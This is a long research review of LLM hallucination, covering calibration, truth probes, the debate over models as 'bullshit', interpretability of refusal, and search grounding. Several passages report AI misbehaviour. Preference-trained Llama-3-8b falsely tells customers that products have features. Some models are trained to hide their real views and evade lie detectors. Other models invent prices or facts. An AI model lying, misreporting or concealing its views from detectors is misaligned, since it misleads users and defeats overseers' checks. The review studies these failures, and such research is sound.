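Yona and colleagues argue that the underlying signals are too weak for better reporting to be enough. Most of the published AUROCs they reviewed for factual questions lay between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues' method, which measures disagreement in meaning among repeated answers, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.68 and 0.72 when writing biographies.

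Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with well-calibrated confidence scores and an AUROC of 0.71. A model can make fewer errors by withholding answers below some level of confidence, but it will withhold right answers too. In the simulation, reducing the wrong answers from 25 to 5 per 100 questions also reduced the right answers from 75 to 36, a loss of 52%. With an AUROC of 0.85, the same reduction in errors would still lose about 28% of the right answers. The loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which no published method had reached on questions that demand a lot of knowledge.

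These percentages depend on the simulation. AUROC averages over every possible cutoff, so two models with the same AUROC can lose different numbers of right answers for the same reduction in errors. A model whose mistakes nearly all have very low scores can remove them and lose few right answers, while another may have a few mistakes that score as high as its best answers. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that researchers publish the whole curve of right answers kept against errors made.

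Some researchers conjecture that models may fundamentally be unable to separate truths from errors perfectly. They cite a study that trained models to confess their misbehaviour. The models learned to admit deliberate violations of safety rules, but the training did little to make them admit hallucinations, perhaps because they had no information that would have revealed the error. Tests by Kim and colleagues are consistent with this. Methods for detecting hallucinations flagged responses that openly expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors, so they worked best where the reader already had a warning.

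Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination more to incentives, since most tests reward guessing. The two explanations predict different results if a developer starts rewarding abstention. If models can already tell what they know from what they don't, wrong answers should disappear and most right ones should remain. If they can't, a large share of the right answers will disappear too.

### Testing the conjecture on newer models

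In May 2026, Yona and colleagues published a plot of leading models' results on a test of short factual questions. No model in it combined many right answers with very few errors. Gemini 4 Argon, released that autumn, came much closer to that combination on a different test, AA-Omniscience, with about 48 right answers and 2 wrong ones per 100 questions.

Argon left about 50 questions unanswered, and those figures do not show how many it could have got right. We can still estimate the loss by treating its choice to answer or decline as a two-value confidence score. The table shows what the result would imply if Argon had withheld 0, 10 or 20 right answers.

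| Right answers withheld | Right answers if it had to answer everything | Share of right answers lost | AUROC of the choice to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 58 | 17% | 0.89 |
| 20 | 68 | 29% | 0.82 |

The last row is a pessimistic guess, because it uses 68, the accuracy of Claude Fable 5.1, which was the highest on the test. Even then, Argon would be near the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found, and a finer-grained score behind the choice would normally do better than the choice itself. With an AUROC of 0.71 and scores distributed as in their simulation, a model would have to be able to answer about 90 questions correctly to end up with 48 right answers and 2 wrong ones.

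The conjecture, read literally, has not been refuted, since Argon still made errors and nobody has shown perfect separation. The practical warning, that a model must give up about half of its right answers to reach a very low error rate, seems too pessimistic for Argon. But Argon may have succeeded partly because it declines whole kinds of question, or because a separate system checks its answers.

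### Faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose that models aim for faithful uncertainty, meaning that the confidence expressed in an answer's wording matches the model's internal confidence in that answer. This doesn't require a model to perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. Abstaining on all of them would avoid 40 errors but lose 60 right answers. The model could instead give all 100 as guesses, so that the user gets the 60 right answers and a warning that any of the 100 may be wrong.

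They measure internal confidence by sampling more answers:

confidence(A) = 1 − the share of repeated answers that contradict A.

They measure wording by its decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give to the claim on the strength of the wording alone. Faithfulness is then

1 − the average of |decisiveness(A) − confidence(A)|

over the claims in a response. Suppose a model says flatly that somebody was born in 1961, and 4 of 10 repeated answers give another year. Its confidence is 0.6. If readers take the flat statement as 95% likely, faithfulness is 0.65. With "probably 1961", which readers might take as 60% likely, it would be 1. On a version of the measure that weights all levels of confidence equally, a model whose wording has no connection with its confidence scores 0.5. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

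This goal should be easier to reach than eliminating errors, because the model's wording has to match only the model's own state, which developers can measure without knowing the right answer. But the discrimination problem remains. A faithful "probably" means that the model might answer differently next time. It helps the user judge whether the birth year is right only to the extent that unstable answers are wrong more often than stable ones, which AUROC measures.

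Some errors would also remain hallucinations. A model that repeats the myth about the human brain in every sample has full confidence in it, so stating it as fact is faithful to that confidence. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes and think only more knowledge can remove them.

Training models to be faithful is also difficult. A fixed set of examples may teach a model to say "I don't know" about a fact it has stored, which is the reverse of the problem Schulman described. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, and so sound uncertain without using its own uncertainty.

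### By-product or self-knowledge

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation suggests a deflationary reading, on which base models are calibrated because miscalibration would make them worse at predicting text, and most of that text happens to be true. This process does not require a concern for truth or even a concept of it. Calibration is weak after preference training, which fits this reading because that training no longer rewards matching the statistics of text.

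On the opposite reading, calibration is a limited form of self-knowledge, which a system indifferent to truth would lack. But a model that predicts whether it will answer correctly might only have learned which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two models of the same size with different training data and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model was more confident on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other did. Average confidence was 46% against 41% for the first model, and 48% against 41% for the second. The models therefore had some information about themselves, but the differences are small, and most of what they had learned was probably about the difficulty of the questions.

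The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns where calibration came from and the second concerns what the model can do with it. Nakkiran and colleagues' own explanation requires the model to carry information about its future answers, which is a modest kind of self-knowledge, whatever produced it.

A better test would control for difficulty. Researchers could invent 200 people and mention all of them equally often in a model's training text, but give birthdays for only 100. They would then ask the model, before it answers, whether it knows each birthday. If its confidence depends only on how familiar a name is or how hard such questions usually are, both groups should get the same confidence. Higher confidence for the 100 whose birthdays it had seen would suggest that the model can tell what it knows. Kadavath and colleagues ran a similar test, but put the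 information in the prompt instead of the training text. Their predictor estimated an 18% chance that the model knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and a 78% chance once the prompt included an encyclopedia article about Idaho's.

Questions about common misconceptions test whether a model's confidence follows the truth or only what people write. Nakkiran and colleagues say that poor calibration on such questions would be consistent with their theory, because the usual answer in the training text is wrong. Yet Kadavath and colleagues' largest models were well calibrated on a set of common misconceptions when they could see the answer options. This result counts against the crudest deflationary reading, that confidence only reflects how often a claim is repeated. Poor calibration would have been weak evidence against self-knowledge, since people who believe a myth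 are usually confident of it too.

The weakest part of the opposite reading is the claim that a system indifferent to truth would lack calibration. Frankfurt's bullshitter may know that he has no idea what he is talking about and keep talking anyway. Evidence against indifference would therefore have to show that a model's confidence affects what it asserts. Kumaran found such evidence in one model, Gemma 4. When he shifted its internal activity along a direction associated with stated confidence, its decisions to abstain shifted too. Under his standard instructions, models also withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in all 24 combinations of model and test, but by only 3 to 26 percentage points.

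## Internal signals of truth and the charge of indifference to truth

Kumaran found that a state inside Gemma 4 can affect what the model asserts, so it matters whether any such state tracks the truth. Some philosophers expect that none does. They think language models are indifferent to truth, and that "bullshit" is the correct technical term for what they produce.

### The charge

Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to truth, but he does hide what he is up to. For example, a student who skipped the reading and pads an essay with impressive phrases wants the examiner to think he is reporting what he learned. Some of his sentences may be true, because bullshit need not be false.

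Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, count any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead people about what he is doing, and soft bullshit if he does not. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it does not.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
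3. If it has some, they reflect its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text rather than accurate text.
4. Either way, it is indifferent to the truth of its output.

On their account, even ChatGPT's correct answers are bullshit. More tentatively, they suggest that it may produce hard bullshit too, because it was trained to pass for a speaker with beliefs.

The second step is hard to dispute but uninformative. A rock has no intentions either, and Hicks and colleagues reply that rocks, unlike ChatGPT, do not produce text that looks like assertion. But if a lack of intentions is enough for indifference, no discovery about the inside of a model could count against the charge. The third step could more easily be false, because a system trained for another purpose may track the truth as a means to it, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations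 in LLMs*. If the charge rests on the third step, it implies that no state inside a model both tracks the truth and guides what the model says. A state that only tracked the truth would not refute the charge, because a bullshitter may know the truth and ignore it.

*Language Without Propositions* goes further and denies that a model even has the concept of truth, which a bullshitter has but ignores. Mácha should therefore expect researchers to find no representation of truth in a model. Finding a truth signal that the model never used would refute him but not Hicks and colleagues.

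Other replies dispute the definition. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the charge has implausible implications and that talk of bullshit is counterproductive in education. He also reviews earlier replies by Fisher, by Tigard, and by Gunkel and Coghlan, and finds that none fully answers the argument on its own terms. One proposal in this debate is that a mindless system bullshits when it answers a factual question without assessing whether the answer is true. Another is to look for flaws in the output, so that an accurate list of articles does not count as bullshit merely because a chatbot wrote it.

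Under the proposal about assessment, developers could remove bullshit. When asked in October 2023 about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond, ChatGPT gave a detailed account of a garden party in 1992. A month later, it answered the same question by saying that no such incident was on record. If OpenAI had added a check on factual claims in the meantime, ChatGPT would have stopped bullshitting in this sense, at least on questions like this one. But we can't tell from two answers to one question whether OpenAI added such a check.

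*The Polite Liar* (2025) defends the charge by arguing that preference training rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth, so it never pushes a model towards truth as such. Schulman's warning about human raters suggests that this is plausible for claims raters can't check, but too strong as a general rule. The argument also suggests measuring whether preference training weakens the connection between a model's internal estimate of the truth and its assertions.

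### How a probe works

A probe takes some of a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a sentence, and predicts from them whether the sentence is true. The probe does not receive the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring whether someone believes a claim solely from a brain scan taken while the person considers it.

To train a probe, researchers collect sentences they know to be true or false, run each through the model and save the activations, often those at the last token. They adjust the probe until it separates the true sentences from the false ones, then test it on new sentences. Azaria and Mitchell published an influential probe of this kind in 2023. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they recorded activations at five depths in two 32-layer models. They trained a small neural network on sentences about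 five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it could not succeed only by learning facts about the training topics. The probe was accurate on their sentences.

Burns and colleagues had already found a way to do without labels in 2022. Their probe gives a probability p⁺ to a statement and p⁻ to its negation, and training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.1 to "Paris is not in France" has a loss of 0.01. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25. Burns and colleagues hoped that a probe with a low loss across many statements would be detecting truth.

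Marks and Tegmark looked for a single direction in 2023. They averaged a model's activations for true statements, did the same for false ones and subtracted:

truth direction = average(true) − average(false).

The further a new statement's activations lie along this direction, the more likely the probe is to classify it as true. Changing the activations along this direction while the model was judging statements made it treat false statements as true and true ones as false, which suggests that the model was using this information and not merely containing it.

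Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that the two earlier methods fail in a basic way. Azaria and Mitchell's data contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, the probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when its training data included other negated sentences. Guessing would score about 50%. Burns and colleagues' method, which uses no labels, was also fragile. The model tested was LLaMA 30b, according to *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a post about the same work.

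Better methods have since solved the problem with negation. Researchers have built a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy, and more capable models have more consistent truth directions, particularly for negated statements. But Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection is harder to answer. To train a probe, researchers need facts that nobody disputes, and on such facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being something most Westerners believe. The formula of Burns and colleagues cannot separate truth from these properties either, because if most Westerners believe a statement, they do not believe its negation. Adding negations to the data rules out only one of many wrong interpretations of the probe.

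### Whether probes generalise

Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, probed models' own answers and found that information about whether an answer was right is concentrated in the answer's tokens. Their probes predicted errors better when applied to those tokens, such as "Canberra" in "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland", than when applied to the end of the sentence. But a probe trained on one kind of task often failed on another. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* explains that the patterns depend on how a model encodes the relevant knowledge, which makes it hard to build one lie detector for all situations.

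*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests whether a probe still works when statements are changed superficially. For the altered statements, it uses the layer where the probe worked best on the originals. It concludes that true and false statements become harder to separate as their form becomes less like the model's training text. This makes it harder to interpret the signal as a belief, because a person who believes that Paris is in France does not believe it less when the sentence contains a spelling mistake.

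Another difficulty is that models can play characters. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, told three models to adopt personas whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 human-reviewed responses. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same persona. If only the false answers came from a conspiracy theorist, a probe could score well by detecting the persona instead of the falsehood. An actor who says on stage that the Earth is flat still believes it is round. The results from these probes do not show that a model similarly keeps what it says in character separate from what it believes.

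In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) prompted 31 models to lie and found that all four of his lie detectors worked better on more capable models. He then tested 13 models that developers had trained to hold one view and state another, using their written reasoning to check that they held the hidden view. Every detector that relied on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the reasoning still worked well, with an accuracy of 82% averaged over lies and honest answers, partly because Cooney had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden view.

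A probe may fail because the model contains no truth signal, or because the probe learned to detect something else, so the failures do not support Mácha's conclusion that models lack any representation of truth. But they mean that high accuracy on one set of sentences is poor evidence that a probe has found such a representation.

### Information that does not reach the answer

If a model's answers reflected everything in its activations, a probe would have little to add. Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this by comparing how well a model and a probe rank possible answers to the same question. They measured knowledge of a question as

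K = the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one scores higher.

Suppose a question has two wordings of the right answer and three wrong answers, which makes six pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. If the model gives the right answer a higher probability in three pairs, its external knowledge is 0.5. If a probe of its activations ranks the right answer higher in five, its internal knowledge is 0.83. Across three open models, internal knowledge was on average 40% higher than external knowledge. For some questions, the probe ranked every right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

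Part of this gap may come from the difference between recognising an answer and recalling it. Many people who cannot name the capital of Kazakhstan would pick it from a list. The probe was also trained on labelled answers, and the model's own output had no such help. Still, the probe's only input was the activations, so they must have contained information that the model did not use in its answers. This result counts against Mácha more than against Hicks and colleagues, who can reply that they would expect a bullshitter to have a signal that does not affect what the bullshitter says.

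However, a system can fail to use its information without being indifferent to it. Communications of the ACM describes how Mor Geva's group traced the way models answer questions such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" The models readily identified Stevie Wonder early in processing, but failed to find his mother if his name did not reach later stages quickly enough. A model might therefore have both facts and still give a false answer.

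Kim and colleagues estimated how common error despite knowledge is. They asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, short factual questions without search, then sorted the wrong answers with their rewording test. A mistake counted as an error despite knowledge if any version of the question produced the right answer, as uncertainty if none did but the model expressed doubt at least once, and otherwise as a confabulation. They ran the test first with instructions that asked only for an answer, then with an added instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know". The table shows how the wrong answers divided among the three categories with about ten rewordings.

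| | Answer-only instructions | With permission to say "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Error despite knowledge | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

The method guarantees part of the dramatic fall in confabulation. Because the new instruction was added to the old ones, confabulations could only become rarer, and a single "I don't know" was enough to reclassify a question. The result shows that the models could express uncertainty, when they had permission, on most of the questions that had counted as confabulations, but not that they would do so reliably.

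Some right answers were probably lucky guesses, which also inflates the 62%. Even so, methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the flagged errors that models made despite knowledge, but only 4% of the flagged confabulations. Signals taken from internal states were the best uncertainty signals for detecting confabulations, which contain no verbal hint of doubt. But when models were allowed to say they didn't know, the uncertainty-based detectors still missed half of the remaining confabulations.

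Sometimes a model has the knowledge to answer correctly but gives a wrong answer, with no sign of doubt even in the token probabilities. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly and made seemingly trivial changes to the prompt. Across several models and sets of questions, this sometimes led to wrong answers given with high certainty. A rule that makes a model abstain when its confidence is low would miss these errors. Yona and colleagues cite this work as evidence that even the internal states often lack the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones. That claim is a little too strong for these cases, because Simhi and colleagues also built a probe that reduced such errors better than existing methods.

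### How a model comes to refuse or guess

Probes show what information a network contains, but not how the network uses it. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to trace the use directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they describe how they replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute built from "features", each of which becomes active in response to something people can recognise, such as a familiar name. They then followed how features strengthen or suppress one another. For questions about people, they found roughly this sequence:

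1. When a user asks the assistant a question, a group of "can't answer" features becomes active by default. If nothing interferes, the model says it lacks the information.
2. If the question names somebody familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active.
3. The known-entity features suppress the "can't answer" features, which removes the refusal.
4. Other parts of the network retrieve the sport, and the model answers "basketball".

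With the invented name Michael Batkin, step 2 does not occur, so the default refusal stays active and the model answers that it doesn't know. To test this explanation, the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features, and the model then answered that Batkin played chess.

A hallucination can occur when step 2 succeeds and step 4 fails. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. According to Lindsey and colleagues, his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, but the model could not retrieve one of his papers, so it produced a plausible title. Something similar might explain why DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Adam Kalai, whose name appears on many papers, though that model may work differently.

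Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found related signals in other models. Some directions in the models' activations indicated that a name was familiar, and others that it was unfamiliar. Strengthening the unfamiliarity directions could make a model refuse questions about familiar athletes or films, while strengthening the familiarity directions could make it invent details about unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliarity signal also interfered with the parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name forward to the answer. The researchers found these directions with tools trained on a base model, but the same directions controlled refusals in the assistant, so post-training had apparently reused a distinction already present in the base model.

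These interventions are better evidence against the charge than probe accuracy is, because they show that an internal signal changes what a model asserts. A person who declines to answer questions about strangers is not behaving like Frankfurt's bullshitter. But the signal tracks whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has the fact. A model that relies on this signal answers whenever the name is familiar, so it does worst on familiar names about which it has few facts.

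The evidence from Haiku is also limited. Lindsey and colleagues studied a substitute for the real network, and they report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The mechanism may be one of several that determine whether a model answers.

### When training weakens the link

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, ran the experiment that *The Polite Liar* suggests. They propose a Bullshit Index:

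BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement being true and whether it claims that the statement is true. Take four statements to which a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, r is 0 and the index is 1. If it denies the first two and asserts the others, the index is again 0.01, because a consistent liar pays as much attention to the truth as an honest speaker. Honest mistakes also leave the index low.

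Liang and colleagues used a simulated shop to test the effect of training. An AI assistant helped customers choose among products, and the customers could see only the prices. The assistant had a feature list, which might show that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, show that it didn't, or leave the entry blank. They compared Llama-3-8b, a small open model, before and after preference training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often the model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

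| What the assistant's table showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by about 0.29 after training. Liang and colleagues argue that the model had become less committed to reporting the information it had, rather than much more confused about the products. The clearest cases are the false claims about features the product lacked, because the model had been given the correct information.

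These results support *The Polite Liar* for this kind of training, where the people giving feedback could not check the claims. The test was harsh, since it used small models and rewarded them for pleasing customers immediately. It also measured "belief" by the probability the model gave to an answer to a multiple-choice question. That probability is another form of output, so it may not capture an internal state separate from what the model says. More importantly, the experiment counts against the view that every language model is indifferent to truth by design, because the assistant's claims followed its information much more closely before the training. If indifference comes in degrees and depends on the reward, developers can reduce it as well as increase it.

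### Four tests for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein offer four conditions for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each can be met by degrees. They do not assume that any model meets these conditions, and they think attributing beliefs to a model that did not would be unhelpful.

The state should be *accurate* on questions where we would expect the model to be right. This requirement resembles Davidson's principle of charity and doesn't demand accuracy on every subject. An interpreter trying to understand a foreign speaker starts with whether it is raining, not with monetary policy. Probes pass this test on simple facts, but passing means little by itself because many other properties coincide with truth on such facts.

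*Coherence* requires the state to be consistent with logic and meaning. If a probe indicates that a model believes "the cup is to the right of the dog", it should indicate the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup" and the opposite for the negation. It should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Azaria and Mitchell's probe failed this test badly. Newer probes handle negation better but are still too sensitive to superficial form. Perfect coherence would be too strict a requirement, since people don't achieve it either.

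*Uniformity* requires that a probe trained on cities also work on plants and arithmetic without changes to how it reads the activations. The evidence for it is weak. Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions even for positive and negative statements about cities, and Orgad and colleagues' probes often failed on new kinds of task. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) provides more favorable evidence. It used truth classifiers to check whether models internally treated their answers about their own consciousness as true, and the results were stable across changes to the classifiers' training data. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for researchers' convenience. A model could track truth with a different signal for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single probe could find them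 all.

Finally, the model should *use* the state as a belief. Suppose somebody is leaving the house in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model that represents umbrellas as keeping people dry should recommend the umbrella. If researchers shift its representation of that claim towards false, it should recommend the newspaper. Using a state as a belief does not require honesty, since a deceptive model would also need accurate beliefs.

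Marks and Tegmark's interventions meet this condition when a model judges whether a statement is true. The umbrella case requires more, because the model has to apply the fact to a decision about something else. The known-entity signals clearly affect what a model asserts, but they track familiarity. There is therefore little evidence that models use a general truth signal in ordinary answers, and Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that models don't use much of the information available to them.

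Together, the findings make Mácha's prediction hard to maintain, at least if a representation of truth need not be a separate unit for each proposition. They are somewhat weaker evidence against Hicks and colleagues' charge that models are indifferent to truth. Researchers have found a signal that tracks truth and guides a model's judgements in a narrow setting, which is enough to reject the claim that no such signal exists. But nobody has shown that one such signal guides a model's assertions across subjects, so the model could still be indifferent to truth on many of them.

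### Propositional interpretability

Chalmers wants researchers to look for more than a signal of truth. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that something is so, wanting it to be so or thinking it probable. He does not assume that a system with such attitudes is conscious. Much current work identifies concepts instead, but researchers who find that the concepts "dog", "man" and "bite" are active can't tell from this whether the model represents a dog biting a man or a man biting a dog. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of all of a system's relevant attitudes.

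He also answers the objection that models cannot have beliefs because they do not value truth. He argues that fine-tuning often rewards true answers, and that a model may need generally true beliefs to predict text well. Mácha replies that the most probable sentence can be false, as when a myth is more common than its correction. That is correct, but it does not follow that the model fails to distinguish the probable sentence from the true one. Training text includes both articles that debunk the myth and pages that repeat it, and a model that can distinguish the two will predict both better.

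Mácha's second objection is that Chalmers looks for propositions in the network's middle layers, which Mácha thinks post-training creates and later edits disrupt. But the middle layers are the ones between the input and the output, and pretraining shapes them before post-training begins. Edits can disturb what these layers store, as in the Namibia experiment, but a head injury can disturb human memories too.

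Mácha's argument about justification is stronger. Chalmers points out that people also give many wrong answers, yet we don't deny that they have beliefs. Mácha answers that people make mistakes against a background of beliefs they can justify, whereas a model produces true and false sentences by the same statistical mechanism. The work on Haiku shows that the mechanism differs in some respects, since the correct answer about Michael Jordan involved retrieving a fact and the false one about Karpathy apparently did not. But it gives no evidence that Haiku had reasons for believing either answer.

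A thought log could help decide what kind of error a hallucination is. If the log for the Karpathy question showed that Haiku assigned a high probability to Karpathy having written the paper, the answer would be an honest mistake. If it showed a low probability and Haiku stated the title anyway, the answer would fit Frankfurt's description much better. In their tracing, Lindsey and colleagues found a familiar name and a suppressed refusal, which are compatible with both explanations.

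## Whether contact with the world reduces hallucination

If models hallucinate because their words refer to nothing, then connecting them to the world should make them hallucinate less. Developers have given many models search engines, documents, images and measuring tools, which is the closest thing to an experiment testing the deflationary explanation. But this access can reduce false statements in three ways, only one of which involves reference.

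Contact with the world can supply a missing fact, as when a model looks up Adam Kalai's birthday instead of guessing. It can give feedback on errors, as when a program crashes and the model rewrites the faulty line. It can also establish what words refer to, by connecting the word "elm" with elms. A historian gets fewer dates wrong when she can check an encyclopedia, although her words referred to the same events before she opened it. So a fall in hallucination supports the deflationary explanation only if it is larger than the added facts and feedback can explain.

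One way to test whether models hallucinate because their words aren't connected to the things they name is to give a model that connection and then ask about things it doesn't reveal. A model trained on thousands of photographs of elms and beeches should make fewer mistakes about the shape of their leaves, because the photographs show it. If the missing connection causes hallucination, the model should also invent less about matters no photograph shows, such as when Dutch elm disease reached a particular town. If it improves only on leaves, the photographs helped by supplying facts.

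Researchers could also keep the information constant by comparing a photograph with an equally informative written description. If a model makes false statements in 60% of its answers when given neither, and in 35% when given either one, then contact with the image has added nothing beyond the information it conveys.

### The same models with and without search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with and without web search in conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge checked whether the source existed and supported the claim. The table shows the percentage of claims that failed this check or, for programming, the percentage of responses that contained an invented package, function or installation command. The denominator includes correct claims, so these rates are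 not comparable with those on AA-Omniscience.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. Two of the eight rates rose, but by so little that chance could explain it. Opus improved most on research and medicine, where the questions came from particular papers and guidelines whose details a model is unlikely to have memorised. We would expect this if search helps by supplying missing facts.

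Google's FACTS benchmark shows an even larger gap between scores with and without search, but its two tests contain different questions, so the gap does not measure how much search helps. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 4.5 Opus got 31% right on the closed-book test and 73% on the search test. On one set of two-step questions, Gemini models of the time got 30% right without search and 38% with it. Such a question might ask where Yoko Ono's spouse was born, so the model first has to work out that the spouse is John Lennon.

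Cheng and colleagues removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without searching. With search, the same model got 60% of the remaining questions right. It might have got a few of them right on a second attempt without search, but surely not 60%.

Search does much less to stop a model from guessing when the model can't find the answer. In the FACTS search test, Gemini 3 Pro got 84% of the questions right, declined 4% and got the other 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate, as AA-Omniscience defines it, was therefore about 73%. By the same calculation, the rate for Claude 4.5 Opus was about 37%. All the models in the test used the same search engine, so the difference must come from how they used it.

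### Real sources that do not support the claim

A model with search can cite a real web page for something the page does not contain. Fan and colleagues give an example in which the paper that introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, is cited for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to that paper, the answers to SimpleQA questions must not change over time.

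On research questions, search greatly reduced the share of claims with invented or misdescribed sources, from 39% to 7% for Opus 4.5 and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's. Among claims that cited a genuine source, the unsupported share fell from about 74% to 24% for Opus, but only from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

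Lack of contact with the world is a poor explanation for these errors, because the model is misreporting a text. A model can receive every word of a web page, which is all a human reader gets.

The judge in HalluHard, which decides whether a source supports a claim, is also a language model, a version of GPT-5 mini. In a check of about 120 claims, it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators 88% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. A deflationist could reply that having the words of a page is not enough, since judging whether it supports a claim requires understanding both. But if a smaller model can usually detect when a source does not support a claim, the errors don't show that language models in general lack this ability.

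A more ordinary explanation is that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2-thinking cited research papers more often, while Opus relied more on encyclopedias, which probably explains part of the difference between them. Students make the same kind of mistake when they cite a paper after reading only the abstract.

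That explanation does not apply when the model has the whole document. One of the FACTS tests supplies a document and tells the model to use nothing else. A response counts as accurate only if it addresses the request and the document supports every claim in it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 36%. However, the automated judges were too strict. In a sample that people had also rated, the two judges accepted only 83% and 73% of the responses that people had accepted. Even a faultless model might therefore score only about 78%, so the judges' strictness could explain most of Gemini's shortfall, but it cannot explain a score as low as o3's.

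*Calling the AI bluff* (2026) reports a small test by Earn Honest Dollar, a marketplace where AI agents sell services to one another. Sixteen models had to extract a detail, such as a product's current price, from pairs of web pages that differed in one row, so that only one page contained the detail. Both pages contained a misleading substitute, such as "Was $493.00". When the detail was missing, the models made up a value 70.7% of the time. With an instruction not to guess, the figure fell to 20.2% on the same pages. Each model did the test only once, but nearly all of them improved greatly. The instruction added no facts about the product and did not connect the word "price" with prices, so most of these inventions depended on how the models interpreted the task.

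### Objects that are not in the picture

Images are a better candidate for contact with the world than search results, because a photograph of an airplane does not depend on anyone's description of the airplane. But models that take images as input also report objects that are not in them, an error called object hallucination.

*MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 118 pictures and on copies edited to remove an important part of the object shown, such as an airplane's engines. The models had to say whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. They correctly reported the part in 93% to 98% of the original pictures, but correctly reported its absence in only 44% to 75% of the edited ones. The scores on the originals are partly misleading, because a model that always answered "clearly visible" would get 100% on them and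 0% on the edited pictures.

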